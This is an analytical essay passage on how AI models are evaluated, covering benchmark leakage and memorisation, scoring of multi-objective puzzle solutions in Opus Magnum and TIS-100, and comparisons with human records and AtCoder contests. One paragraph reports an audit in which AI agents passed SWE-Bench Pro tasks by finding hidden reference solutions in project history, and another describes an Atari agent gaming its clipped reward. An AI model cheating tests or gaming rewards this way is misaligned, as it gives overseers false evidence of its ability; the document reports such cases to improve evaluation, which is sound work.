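A model that reproduces a long text exactly has almost certainly memorised it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which are models before the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a public test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval along with their reference solutions, and copied a typo, "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base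 reproduced 9%.

The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 tests, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four models to last. This correction penalises a model for leaked items it could have solved anyway, and overlooks memorised material that the exact comparison did not detect. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) raises the same objection to existing corrections in general, because they all depend on correctly identifying what has leaked.

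An evaluator could compare a model's TIS-100 programs with players' programs in the same way, after allowing for different label names and mirrored layouts. A match on an easy puzzle would mean very little, because almost anyone who solves the doubling task will write the same three-instruction node. The same is true of machines for simple puzzles in Opus Magnum. A match on a hundred-line program with several arbitrary choices would be hard to explain unless the model had memorised it.

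Other methods check whether a model has trained on the archive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends searching the training data for long overlaps with test items, which usually only the developer can do. It also suggests planting a unique string of characters in the test files, because a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on them. It is too late to do this for files that players have been sharing for years.

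*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses CoDeC, a method that measures a model's confidence in a text before and after the model is given other examples from the same collection. The extra examples usually raise its confidence in new text and lower its confidence in text it has memorised. CoDeC requires the probabilities that the model assigns to words, so evaluators can use it only if the developer makes them available.

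### Changing the puzzle

If a model depends on a memorised solution, a small change to the task should lower its score. MaxxBench alters 89 existing coding tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the changes made the tasks harder.

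The same kind of check can also find no sign of memorisation. For years, the programmer Simon Willison has asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the test is now so famous that people suspect AI companies of training for it. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models make 1,008 drawings, which an AI judge scored. The pelicans on bicycles were no better than the other combinations, even after adjusting for difficulty, and they did not look memorised. Drawing also has an open solution space, but the result is convincing because the pelicans on bicycles were compared with other combinations, such as otters on skateboards.

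An evaluator could rename the instructions in TIS-100, for example by replacing "add" with an invented word. Players' records would remain valid, because a renamed program uses the same number of cycles, nodes and instructions. But a strong model could probably translate a memorised program into the new language. The evaluator could instead change the rules, such as by allowing ten lines per node instead of fifteen. Many memorised programs would then stop working, but many of the records would also become invalid, so the evaluator would need new reference scores.

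### Training on a whole family of puzzles

New rules and puzzles protect against memorised solutions, but a model may still benefit from practice. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010. The player builds a factory that sorts robots by the strip of coloured tape each one carries. One device removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot by that colour, and another adds a colour at the end.

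The researchers tried to prevent models from relying on memorised solutions. Players had published solutions to the original game only as images on old websites. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with their own text language and wrote 14 new families of puzzles. In one family, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence, such as blue, red, red, red.

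The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that could not solve any puzzle in this family even with 128 attempts. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rewarding only complete solutions failed because the model never found one, so they first gave partial credit for each test case a factory passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%, and it could also solve the 100 puzzles set aside for testing.

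Before training, the model's factory for accepting tapes that contain blue, red, red, red rejected a robot at the first colour that didn't fit. It would have rejected a tape with two blues followed by three reds, even though that tape contains the sequence. After training, the factory kept track of how much of the sequence it had seen and treated a second blue as a possible new start. The model had learned a design that works for any sequence, so it could solve puzzles it had never seen by applying one method.

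The same kind of training with partial credit never produced a complete solution on another family of puzzles, in which the factory has to put colours at the front of the tape. Practice on related puzzles helped only if they were similar enough. Training on puzzles about repeating colour patterns prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, but training on puzzles that treat colours as binary numbers did not, although the two kinds of training puzzle were about equally hard.

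Sun and colleagues found similar limits when they trained the model to write programs that predict the path of a bouncing ball. It scored 60–70% on several combinations of skills it had practised only separately, but below 10% on the hard versions of the familiar tasks. Its score stayed near zero on qualitatively new cases, such as paths that repeat perfectly.

These experiments graded every task as pass or fail, so they don't show that training can teach a model to build small or fast factories. But a developer could reward a low cycle count just as easily as a correct result, and Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model on Besiege's simulator scores. An open-ended puzzle game may be easier to train on than a test with an answer key, because the developer can generate new puzzles, run whatever the model builds and reward the better machines without anyone knowing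 the best solution.

Such training might still lead to broader skill. Guanghan Ning thought Claude Opus 5's results were consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but later clarified that the model had also improved overall on the private Witness games, The Decoder reports. Ning compared this to coding, where models first mastered a few prominent tests and then became useful for a much wider range of work as researchers added more varied tests.

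## Whether the quality of a solution can be graded objectively

An evaluator who rewards better machines, in training or in a test, has to decide what makes one machine better than another. A simulator can measure cost, cycles and area exactly, but it can't determine how many units of cost a saved cycle is worth. So a grade for quality depends partly on the evaluator's preferences. Whether a machine works at all is easier to settle, though that also depends on what the evaluator chose to check.

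### Checking that a solution works

A simulator grades the same solution the same way every time, but it checks only the conditions that someone wrote into it. In the test by Pola and colleagues, for example, a TIS-100 program that handled the fixed test cases would pass even if it failed on other inputs.

TIS-100 players have the same problem with the game's three fixed tests. In the monthly contest that arpy0 announced, programs that the simulator flags as cheats can win badges, but different ones from ordinary programs, so the contest in effect has two definitions of a working program. The game uses the name of the puzzle file to generate the three tests, so players who import a puzzle from the clipboard have to rename the file so that everyone optimises for the same data.

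AI agents can also pass a test without doing the task. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts on five tests of AI agents. Agents often cheated by finding the reference solution in the history of a software project's files. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Fable 5 cheated in at least one passing attempt on 73% of 49 tasks. The figure was 11% of 36 tasks for Fable 5.1 and zero of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. The models did not all run under the same conditions, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking them. Luo and colleagues also found that blocking one route to a hidden solution could leave another open.

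This problem also affects benchmarks that don't grade quality, such as SWE-Bench Pro, which marks tasks as passed or failed. TIS-100 may be easier to secure, since a submitted program can only move and change numbers inside a simulated computer. The model that writes the program has more freedom, so the evaluator still has to keep it away from published solutions and the scoring software.

### Two machines for Purified Gold

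Evaluators can sometimes rank two working solutions without judging which metrics matter more. Of the Purified Gold machines described earlier, for example, 425/112/55 (cost/cycles/area) is better than 425/112/76 because it takes up less area for the same cost and cycles. The 540/112/50 machine is harder to rank against 425/112/55 because it saves 5 units of area but costs 115 more.

One way to choose between them is to put a price on area. The smaller machine has the lower total only if one unit of area is worth more than 115 / 5 = 23 units of cost. Other scoring methods do not state a price, but most of them still favour one machine:

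| Method | Cheaper machine (425/112/55) | Smaller machine (540/112/50) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles, ties broken by cost | 112, then 425 | 112, then 540 | Cheaper |
| Cycles, ties broken by area | 112, then 55 | 112, then 50 | Smaller |
| Sum | 592 | 702 | Cheaper |
| Product | 2,618,000 | 3,024,000 | Cheaper |
| Number of frontier points | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Hypervolume, limits of 1,000/200/100 | 2,277,000 | 2,024,000 | Cheaper |
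| Hypervolume, limits of 1,000/200/70 | 759,000 | 809,600 | Smaller |

Lower is better for the sum and the product, and higher is better for hypervolume.

### Tie-breakers, sums and products

The first Opus Magnum leaderboard ranked machines by cycles, then by cost, then by area. Three metrics can be ordered in six ways. The cheaper Purified Gold machine wins under the three orders that put cost ahead of area, and the smaller machine wins under the other three. Ranking with tie-breakers also gives the first metric absolute priority, so a machine that saves one cycle ranks higher no matter how much more it costs. When Biggieblog took over, the leaderboard expanded to nine categories per puzzle, with six for the possible orders and three that ranked by one metric and broke ties by the product of the other two.

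In early 2018, players also began ranking solutions by the sum of all three metrics. The sum gives equal weight to one unit of cost, one cycle and one unit of area, although the size of a unit of cost is arbitrary. Costs in Opus Magnum are in guilders and are always multiples of five. If the game counted cost in units of 25 guilders instead, the two Purified Gold machines would have sums of 184 and 183.6, and the smaller machine would win.

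The product avoids this problem, because a change of unit multiplies both machines' products by the same number. But using it is still a value judgement, because it counts halving the area as equal to halving the cost. The smaller machine takes up 9% less area but costs 27% more, so its product is worse. An evaluator who cared more about area could raise the area to a power before multiplying, and the smaller machine would win at any power above about 2.5.

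With a sum, a good compromise can also lose whatever weights the evaluator chooses. Suppose someone built a Purified Gold machine that scored 500/112/54. Neither of the other two would beat it outright. But its total would be lower than the cheaper machine's only if a unit of area counted for more than 75 units of cost, and lower than the smaller machine's only if a unit of area counted for less than 10. No weight satisfies both conditions, so this machine could never come first.

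### Distance from the record

Evaluators can grade each score relative to the best known one instead of deciding for themselves what it is worth. Early Opus Magnum tournaments awarded half of their points this way, according to biggieblog's *Recapping the 2023 Opus Magnum Tournament* (2023). If the winning machine cost 80 and another player's cost 100, that player got 80% of the available points.

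The drawback is that a third machine can then reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose, using invented records, that the lowest known cost for Purified Gold were 100, the fewest cycles 112 and the smallest area 20. Averaging the ratio of the record to each machine's result over the three metrics would give the cheaper machine 53.3% and the smaller one 52.8%. If another player then built a machine that cost only 60, the averages would fall to 50.2% and 50.4%, putting the smaller machine ahead. Any score based on an average of such ratios can reverse rankings in this way.

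Scoring by distance from the record also gives some puzzles more influence than others. If most strong players can match the lowest cost, they all get full points and the puzzle barely affects the standings. The tournament's host, panic, dropped this method in 2023 and awarded points only by rank:

points = 300 / (rank + 29)

First place earns 10 points, second place about 9.7 and 31st place 5. A win by one cycle is now worth as much as a win by fifty. The tournament's earlier rank points depended on the number of entrants, so fifth place out of ten earned as little as 100th out of 200. This gave extra weight to hard puzzles with few entrants. Biggieblog prefers the new rules but admits benefiting from the old ones.

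### Combining ranks and votes

Averaging ranks has a similar problem, because adding another model can reverse the order of two models already being compared. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied older language models that had been tested for accuracy, speed and length of output in 57 school and university subjects. In world history, Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth when the researchers averaged each model's rank on the three metrics. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every other model but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so Claude dropped one place on speed. GPT-3.5 was faster than Llama 2, so it kept its place on speed and moved ahead of Claude overall. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

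Evaluators could instead compare two models at a time and give each metric one vote. Then a third model can't affect the result, but the results may not add up to a ranking. In formal logic, the three metrics ordered three of the models as follows:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

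GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 by the same margin, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found loops like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. If a rule produces a consistent ranking of three or more options from any possible set of votes, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options without regard to how voters rank a third, then a single voter decides everything.

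Evaluators can sometimes avoid the theorem's conclusion, because real metrics don't produce every possible set of rankings. For example, majority voting works if the evaluator can arrange the models in a line so that each metric's ratings peak at one point and fall as models get further from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them the metrics fitted this pattern in every subject.

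A consistent ranking may still be one-sided. Two of the three TIS-100 metrics measure size, and only one measures speed. If each metric counted as one vote, the simple doubling program described earlier would beat the faster one by two to one, even though it takes twice as long to output each number.

### Why frontier points do not compare across puzzles

Counting frontier points doesn't require weighting the metrics against each other, because a solution counts as long as no other solution is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. But the number of points depends heavily on the puzzle and the metrics. In the Opus Magnum examples given earlier, players had found 33 points for Seal Solvent and 786 for the simpler tutorial puzzle, Stabilized Water.

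The figure for Stabilized Water is higher partly because, as Biggieblog explains, the leaderboard had by then added instructions, height, width and rate to the original three metrics. It also recorded whether a machine used tracks, and a machine without them could lose its place only to another machine without them. The player Grimmy then set out to find as many points on the frontier as possible. One of the 786 machines would lose its place on the frontier if the leaderboard dropped any one of the seven metrics or the rule about tracks.

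A simple calculation shows why extra metrics matter so much. If the metrics were unrelated and there were no ties, the chance that one of two random solutions beats the other outright on m metrics would be

2 × (1/2)<sup>m</sup>

If the metrics were independent, the chance that one of two random solutions beats the other on every metric would be one in four with three metrics and one in 64 with seven. Real metrics are related, since cheap machines are often small, but each added metric still makes it more likely that neither solution beats the other on all of them.

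A model that found 30 points on Seal Solvent would have nearly equalled the players' total, while 30 points on Stabilized Water would be less than 4% of Grimmy's, so adding the two together would make little sense. Wincon's main ranking limits this problem, because 40 new points on one puzzle earn no more than a single point does. *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) points out that a count also doesn't show how the solutions are spread along the frontier, so ten machines with almost the same scores count for more than three that offer very different choices.

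### What hypervolume assumes

Hypervolume, the measure on which GPT-6 Astra led the TIS-100 test, rewards both the quality and the variety of a set of solutions. The limits in the table above are the reference point, and with three metrics each solution covers a box instead of a rectangle. For a set of solutions P and limits r on m metrics,

hypervolume(P) = volume of the union of [p<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>1</sub>] × … × [p<sub>m</sub>, r<sub>m</sub>] for all p in P

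With limits of 1,000 for cost, 200 for cycles and 100 for area, the box for the cheaper Purified Gold machine has a volume of 575 × 88 × 45 = 2,277,000, and the box for the smaller one has a volume of 460 × 88 × 50 = 2,024,000. The two boxes share a volume of 460 × 88 × 45 = 1,821,600, which counts only once, so a model that built both machines would score 2,479,400, more than for either one alone.

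This method has two advantages. Changing the units doesn't affect the ranking, as *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) notes. And adding a solution to a set always raises the set's hypervolume if no existing member matches or beats that solution and it is within the limits. According to *R2 v2* (2024), only hypervolume and measures based on it are known to have this kind of guarantee.

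But the limits bring the evaluator's preferences back in. As long as both Purified Gold machines are within them, the cheaper machine covers more exactly when

cost limit < 23 × area limit − 725

The 23 is again the price of area at which the two machines are equally good. With a cost limit of 1,000, the cheaper machine wins if the area limit is above 75, and the smaller one wins if it is below. So an evaluator who chooses the limits also chooses a rough price for area, perhaps without realising it.

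Setting the limits very far away doesn't solve the problem, because this favours solutions at the extremes of the frontier.

Researchers who compare optimisation programs often set each limit slightly beyond the worst value on the known frontier. Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, found that this can fail when some programs are much better than others. The weaker programs' solutions all fall outside the limits and score zero, so the measure can't distinguish between them. The same could happen in a test that includes both strong and weak language models. Tang and colleagues instead set the limits a little beyond the scores of the best solutions they could find at random.

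### How players exploited the metrics

Opus Magnum players have spent years finding scoring tricks that the designers did not intend. Evaluators should expect strong models to find some of the same ones.

One glitch let players start a machine without placing the output on the board, and the game then treated the puzzle as solved on cycle 1. Zach Barth, the head of Zachtronics, fixed it. Partly because scores can be faked, the game shows players the "top percentile", the score 1% of the way down the list, rather than the record. This works because honest players outnumber cheaters by well over a hundred to one, but it also hides the best honest results. For the puzzle Visillary Anaesthetic, the game showed 31 cycles when Biggieblog had reached 30 and Grimmy 29.

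Biggieblog found another trick by editing the game's solution files. The game's editor does not let players put one part on top of another, but the game did not check for this when it loaded a file. Overlapping parts made it possible to solve Stabilized Water in 3 cycles without any arms. The atoms appeared directly on top of the glyphs that changed and bonded them, and the finished molecules went straight into the output. The inputs could refill twice per cycle, so the machine made two molecules each cycle.

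Barth admired these machines but deleted their scores from the leaderboard after other players complained, and later let players turn off score submission. The community first treated overlapping parts as cheating, then kept separate records for solutions that used them. An AI model that writes solution files never uses the editor, so the simulator or the software around it has to check for overlaps, as the players' leaderboard now does.

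Other tricks break no rules. Opus Magnum measures cycles and area when the machine delivers its sixth product, so a crash immediately afterwards doesn't affect the score. One category in the 2023 tournament ranked machines by their number of instructions and broke ties by area. Many of the best machines dragged long chains of waste atoms behind them, which took up a lot of area. The player Pazzaz had a machine snap off the end of its chain just before the last delivery, which saved over a hundred units of area. The loose piece caused a collision after the puzzle was solved.

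The tournament discouraged some of this behaviour with another metric. In several earlier puzzles, players had lowered the sum of cost, cycles and area by making a machine behave differently in its first or last loop. That takes many extra instructions, so panic included instructions in the sum as well. Machines that repeated the same loop then did better.

### The split of 2023

Some players had long disliked the cycles metric because it rewards machines that fail after six products. They preferred rate, the average number of cycles per product for a machine that runs forever. Adding rate to the leaderboard alongside the official metrics created a new loophole.

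A player could build a small machine that delivered six products and then switched on different machinery that ran at the best possible rate. One machine for Stabilized Water had an official area of 20 but really used 23, because part of its machinery started only after the puzzle was over. The player madmaster did something similar with cycles in the Quintessential Medium machine described earlier. Each of these scores was accurate, but no single way of running the machine achieved both.

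In early 2023, 12345ieee, who maintained the leaderboard's software, proposed sorting the metrics by when they are measured. Cost is fixed from the start and can be combined with any other metric. Cycles are measured at the sixth product, rate is measured over the long run, and area can be measured at either point. 12345ieee called combinations of scores from the sixth product and scores from the long run "monsters".

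The leaderboard therefore split into two frontiers. The software runs each machine until its sixth product and compares its scores at that point only with other machines' scores at the same point. It then keeps running the machine until the machine settles into a repeating pattern, and measures its rate and area again. If the area keeps growing, the software records it as infinite. The machine for Stabilized Water now has a long-run area of 23, and madmaster's combined record is no longer on either frontier.

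This closed the loophole, but some puzzles require an endless chain of atoms, so even a tidy machine gets an infinite area in the long run. Some machines never settle into a repeating pattern, and the leaderboard gives these no long-run scores. Players have built working computers in Opus Magnum, so Biggieblog compares the general question of whether a machine will run forever to the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

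The community also had to decide how to treat a machine's appearance. Two machines for Litharge Separation had the same cost, cycles and area. One used 408 instructions and looped continuously, and the other used 261 and crashed after the sixth product. Under the new rules, the machine that crashed would eliminate the one that looped, but many players wanted to keep looping machines because their animations look better. After about a day of discussion, the community agreed on the option that pleased the most people, a label that prevents machines that don't loop from eliminating those that do. Biggieblog concedes that this goes against the principle of the split, which was to ignore what happens after the sixth product.

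### What open metrics and code can settle

Supporters of open-ended tests can reply that these choices are at least visible. If an evaluator publishes the metrics, the code and the scores of each solution, anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the results with different ones. An AI judge is harder to question. Pola and colleagues used two AI judges, which ranked the five games in the same order for the quality of the models' code but in quite different orders for the quality of their plans. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which judge was right.

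Wincon lets readers rank the models' TIS-100 results by puzzles with new frontier points, record proximity or puzzles solved. In the earlier table of ten models, the same six lead on the first two measures, but in a different order. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is fourth by puzzles with new frontier points and sixth by record proximity. Switching between these two measures reorders models with similar results, but it doesn't move a weak model into the top six.

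Publishing a metric does not make it a good one, though. Players were able to work out how to exploit the rules for rate and area together because those rules were public. An evaluator could also try many formulas and publish the one that favours a particular model. Choosing the formula before running the models would prevent this, but would also make it harder to fix a loophole that a model discovers during the test.

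Evaluators can reduce their influence further by reporting how far the weights would have to change to reverse a result. For the two Purified Gold machines, they could report that the cheaper one is better unless a unit of area is worth more than 23 units of cost. Two people with different amounts of space could both accept that statement and still choose different machines.

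## What the human records used as reference scores represent

Many evaluators compare a model's result with human records. A record may come from years of work by hundreds of people or one evening of work by a single player. Whether beating a record is impressive depends on how many people tried to set it, how long they spent, which metric they were trying to improve and whether they could copy each other.

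### Atari scores before and after world records

AI researchers met this problem earlier with Atari games, which they used to test agents that learn by trial and error. They usually reported results on a scale where random play scored 0% and a human games tester scored 100%:

normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

On this scale, a leading agent called Rainbow had a median score of about 200%, which made it look twice as good as a person. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) replaced the tester's scores with world records, which they found for 58 of 61 games. The median world record was about 4,400% on the old scale. With the records set at 100%, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

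Suppose that in one game random play scores 0 points, the tester scores 1,000, Rainbow scores 2,000 and the human record is 44,000. Rainbow then scores 200% against the tester and 4.5% against the record. Both figures are accurate, but only the second is relevant to a claim that an agent plays better than any human.

Playing time explains little of the gap between the published scores and the human records. The published scores came from games of at most 30 minutes, while people had played for several hours to set the records. But when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, removing the 30-minute limit raised its median score only from 2.61% to 2.83%.

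In some games the agent was also trained toward a different goal from the record holders' goal. Rainbow's training counted any reward above 1 as 1. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300 points, which counted the same as knocking over one pin, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins over one at a time.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also used world records as the reference when it rescored several later agents, including MuZero and Agent57.

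### How Opus Magnum players made their records

An Atari record is one person's best game. An Opus Magnum record is often the latest in a series of machines by different players.

Obyekt's 2017 leaderboard covered only a few puzzles that seemed interesting, and every entry came with an animation that others could copy. On Purified Gold, the player SeerSkye entered the obvious 112-cycle machine, with a separate arm for every move. Over the next couple of weeks, other players switched to multi-arms, which cost 50% more than a basic arm but can replace several of them. NoHatCoder's 425-cost machine also turned copper into silver and silver into gold on the same glyph, which saved the cost of a second glyph and some of the arms it would have needed. Others then reduced the area, and after two months Reaper392 had the best entry.

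By then players had worked hard on this record, but only to minimize cycles first and cost second. Nobody competing on Obyekt's leaderboard had a reason to build the 540/112/50 machine, which uses less area but costs more.

When Biggieblog took over the leaderboard and extended it to every puzzle, the leaderboard also stopped naming record holders. Naming them had meant either listing everyone who had contributed to a design or letting someone claim a record by slightly improving another player's machine. Biggieblog says players collaborated more openly once the names were gone. Players who wanted to keep their designs secret could still enter tournaments.

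12345ieee later programmed the leaderboard's bot to keep the whole Pareto frontier. F43nd1r's website charts the frontier with a dot for each machine, and a player can click a dot, download the solution file and start improving it.

This system probably produces better records, but it also makes them harder to interpret. An evaluator can't tell from a score without names whether one person or twenty contributed to the machine. Even an old record may not be final. biggieblog's *Reaching Long-Awaited Perfection on Opus Magnum's Final Level* (2024) celebrates a machine that the player Artem posted almost seven years after the game came out. A model that built the same machine would have made a discovery a month before Artem's post, but only tied with Artem a month after it.

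### Histograms and the top percentile

The game's own histograms use a separate database of each player's lowest cost, cycle count and area, which may come from three different machines. For example, a player who had built both the 425/112/55 and 540/112/50 machines for Purified Gold would appear with a cost of 425, 112 cycles and an area of 50. If both machines are on the frontier, no known machine has all three scores, because it would beat them both.

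Comparing one machine with all three of a player's numbers would therefore set a target that the player may never have reached with a single machine. It would be fairer to let the model build several machines and use its best result on each metric, as the game does for people.

The game shows the top-percentile score instead of the record because the very lowest scores may be fake. That score is easier to match than the record. On Visillary Anaesthetic, a model that matched it would be level with the top 1% of players, but its machine would take 7% more cycles than Grimmy's.

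The number of players affects the record more than the top percentile. If ten times as many equally skilled players tried a puzzle, the record would probably improve, while the top percentile would stay about the same. The top percentile does depend on who plays, because the database includes only people who solved the puzzle. On a late, difficult puzzle, the top 1% is the top 1% of the players who reached and solved it.

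Even matching the record may mean little on an easy puzzle. According to Biggieblog, a skilled player can often reach the theoretical minimum for one metric without too much effort, especially in the main campaign. On many of those puzzles, Biggieblog's best friends on Steam all have the same score.

### Strong models that look weak

The more people have tried a puzzle, the better its record is likely to be, so a model can look weaker on a popular puzzle than on an obscure one. Suppose players' scores follow a bell curve and a model scores two standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 98% of players. The best of ten players is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. The model would therefore usually beat a record set among ten players but not one set among 1,000.

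Copying makes the record for the popular puzzle even harder to match. The calculation assumes that all the players work alone, but in Opus Magnum they can start from the best machine so far and improve it. After a few rounds of improvements, the record may be better than anything one player could have built from scratch.

Wincon's TIS-100 test similarly compares at most 45 minutes of a model's work per puzzle with a decade of improvements shared among players. A record proximity of 78 therefore doesn't show whether one experienced player, starting from nothing with the same amount of time, would have done better or worse than the model.

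### Easy gains that look like discoveries

A model can also beat a record because hardly anyone has tried to improve it. Suppose that players have made n attempts at a puzzle and models make m new ones. If the models are exactly as good as the players, all the attempts are independent and there are no ties, the chance that the best attempt is one of the new ones is

m / (m + n)

Models that make sixteen new attempts have an 80% chance of producing the best result if players have made only four attempts, but a 1% chance if players have made 1,584, even though the models' skill is the same in both cases.

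New frontier points can be even easier to find, because a puzzle may have many combinations of scores that nobody has tried to reach. If a model had searched the Opus Magnum tutorial puzzle before Grimmy did, it might have found many of the puzzle's 786 frontier points first. Those points would have been new mostly because no player had been interested in them.

Rolamni's chamber-puzzle machine, which repeats a twelve-cycle loop, is an even clearer case. With N copies of the loop, its instruction tape has

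852 + 77N

instructions. Each added copy lowers the rate slightly and adds 77 instructions, so no member of the family beats another on both. Within the leaderboard's limit on instructions, the family could supply up to 201 points on a frontier that includes both metrics. Biggieblog mentions the difficulty of deciding which of these solutions are worth keeping. If players had submitted only a few of them, a model could add nearly 200 points by copying and pasting the loop. The original idea would still be Rolamni's.

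### How to tell neglect from skill

Evaluators could start by comparing the number of new points on each puzzle with the number of submissions players had made. If most of the new points are on puzzles with few submissions, a likely explanation is that players had neglected those puzzles. New points on puzzles where many players had competed for years would be much better evidence of skill. Evaluators should count submissions separately for each combination of metrics, since players may have spent years reducing a puzzle's cycles and ignored its mid-sized, fairly fast solutions.

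Submission counts can mislead, though, because leaderboards mostly record successes. If a player finds the best possible solution on the first day, hundreds of others may try to beat it and have nothing to submit, so the puzzle would look neglected. The game's own database could help show whether a record can be beaten. If thousands of players share the lowest cycle count, that count is probably the minimum or close to it.

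The dates of the records are also useful. The TIS-100 leaderboard's GitHub history should show when players last changed each one. A new result is more impressive if players had repeatedly tried and failed to beat the old record than if nobody had tried.

As a third check, an evaluator could run a simple program that makes random changes to the players' solutions and keeps the improvements. Any new point that both the model and this program find required little insight. On TIS-100, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a new frontier point even though it failed to solve ten puzzles, which suggests that at least one gap in the players' frontier was fairly easy to fill.

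Wincon's three cycle records are probably harder to attribute to neglect by players than the other new points, because players compete directly for the lowest cycle count. It would still help to know whether these records were on old campaign puzzles or on tournament puzzles that few people had tried. Players quickly improved on the models' programs, which suggests that many of the new trade-offs had received little attention before, although the players were also starting from the models' ideas.

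### Contestants with a deadline

Human scores from programming contests have fewer unknowns. *ALE-Bench* compares models with the people who entered 40 past AtCoder contests. A typical contest attracts around 1,000 people, who all work on the same new problem with the same scoring rule. Short contests last about four hours, and long ones one to two weeks. Contestants can see each other's scores during the contest but have to guess each other's approaches from those scores.

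The benchmark's software runs the model's program on hidden test cases and calculates where the program would have ranked among the contestants. It then converts the rank into a "performance" figure, using a method similar to chess ratings that takes the field of contestants into account. Most results fall between 0 and 3,500, and the human average is 1,260. Because the conversion uses only rank, a program that narrowly beats the winner gets the same performance figure as one that wins by a wide margin, although their raw scores differ.

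A model's rank against human contestants also depends on how the evaluator combines its contest results. In the original 2025 experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high revised its programs for four hours per problem and reached an average performance of 1,520, in the top 22.3% of contestants. Its AtCoder rating, which the site uses to rank people, put it in the top 11.8%. The rating rewards high scores without penalising low ones, partly to encourage contestants to take risks. People with similar ratings reached a performance of 1,600 in 56.2% of their contests, while the model did so in 32.5%. A few excellent results had made the model look more consistent than it was, so *ALE-Bench* recommends using average performance.

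Scores have risen a lot since then. Sakana AI, the Japanese company that created the benchmark with AtCoder, also built ALE-Agent, which averaged 1,879 on a ten-problem version in 2025, placing it in the top 6.8% of contestants. *Organon* (2026), which describes a system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, reports an average of 2,478.6 on the same ten problems. However, that system started from ALE-Agent's programs, while the contestants wrote theirs from scratch.

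A win over a human record is easier to interpret if the contest's time limit is known. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports that its best agent beat the first-place human program from AHC039, a four-hour contest in which entrants had to draw a polygon with horizontal and vertical sides. According to *ALE-Bench*, contestants who keep working after a contest often beat its best score. So the agent beat the best program people wrote in four hours, but people may be able to write a better one with more time. The problem has also become popular for testing AI systems, and the best of those systems scored slightly higher than this agent.

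In the long contests, the human reference scores reflect much more work. People had up to 367 hours for one problem, while the models in the 2025 experiments still had four hours. O4-mini-high's average performance was 1,677 on the short contests and 1,307 on the long ones. The extra time people had may explain some of that difference, but the benchmark's creators also think models struggle to match the more sophisticated solutions people develop over weeks.

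AI systems have also entered live contests, where nobody has seen the problem before. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that ALE-Agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. Sakana AI says ALE-Agent came first against 804 people in a later contest, using $1,300 of computing power.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals have a much smaller but stronger field. In 2025, an OpenAI model competed for ten hours under the same rules as the human finalists and finished second after the veteran competitor Psyho overtook it at the last moment (The Decoder, *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*). In 2026, OpenAI won easily, even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. Psyho told Understanding AI (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding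 competition*, 2026) that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the AI's score. His estimate is only a guess, but it is easier to understand than a lead in points. Evaluators could measure the same thing on a puzzle game by timing experienced players as they try to match a model's result without seeing its solution.

### Gold medals and reference programs

*OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 machine-learning tasks and ten classic problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. For the machine-learning tasks, the reference is a gold-medal solution from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. For the classic problems, the reference is a program the researchers wrote using standard methods. They chose this over the best answers from industrial solvers because they wanted a stand-in for how human experts reason.

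The model starts from a working but mediocre solution. Its score, much as in *FrontierCS*, is the share of the gap between that solution and the expert's that it closes. If the initial solution is 70% accurate, the expert's is 82% and the model's is 79%, the score is 0.75. If the initial solution had been 76% accurate, the same 79% would score 0.5. The score therefore depends on the quality of both the initial solution and the expert's.

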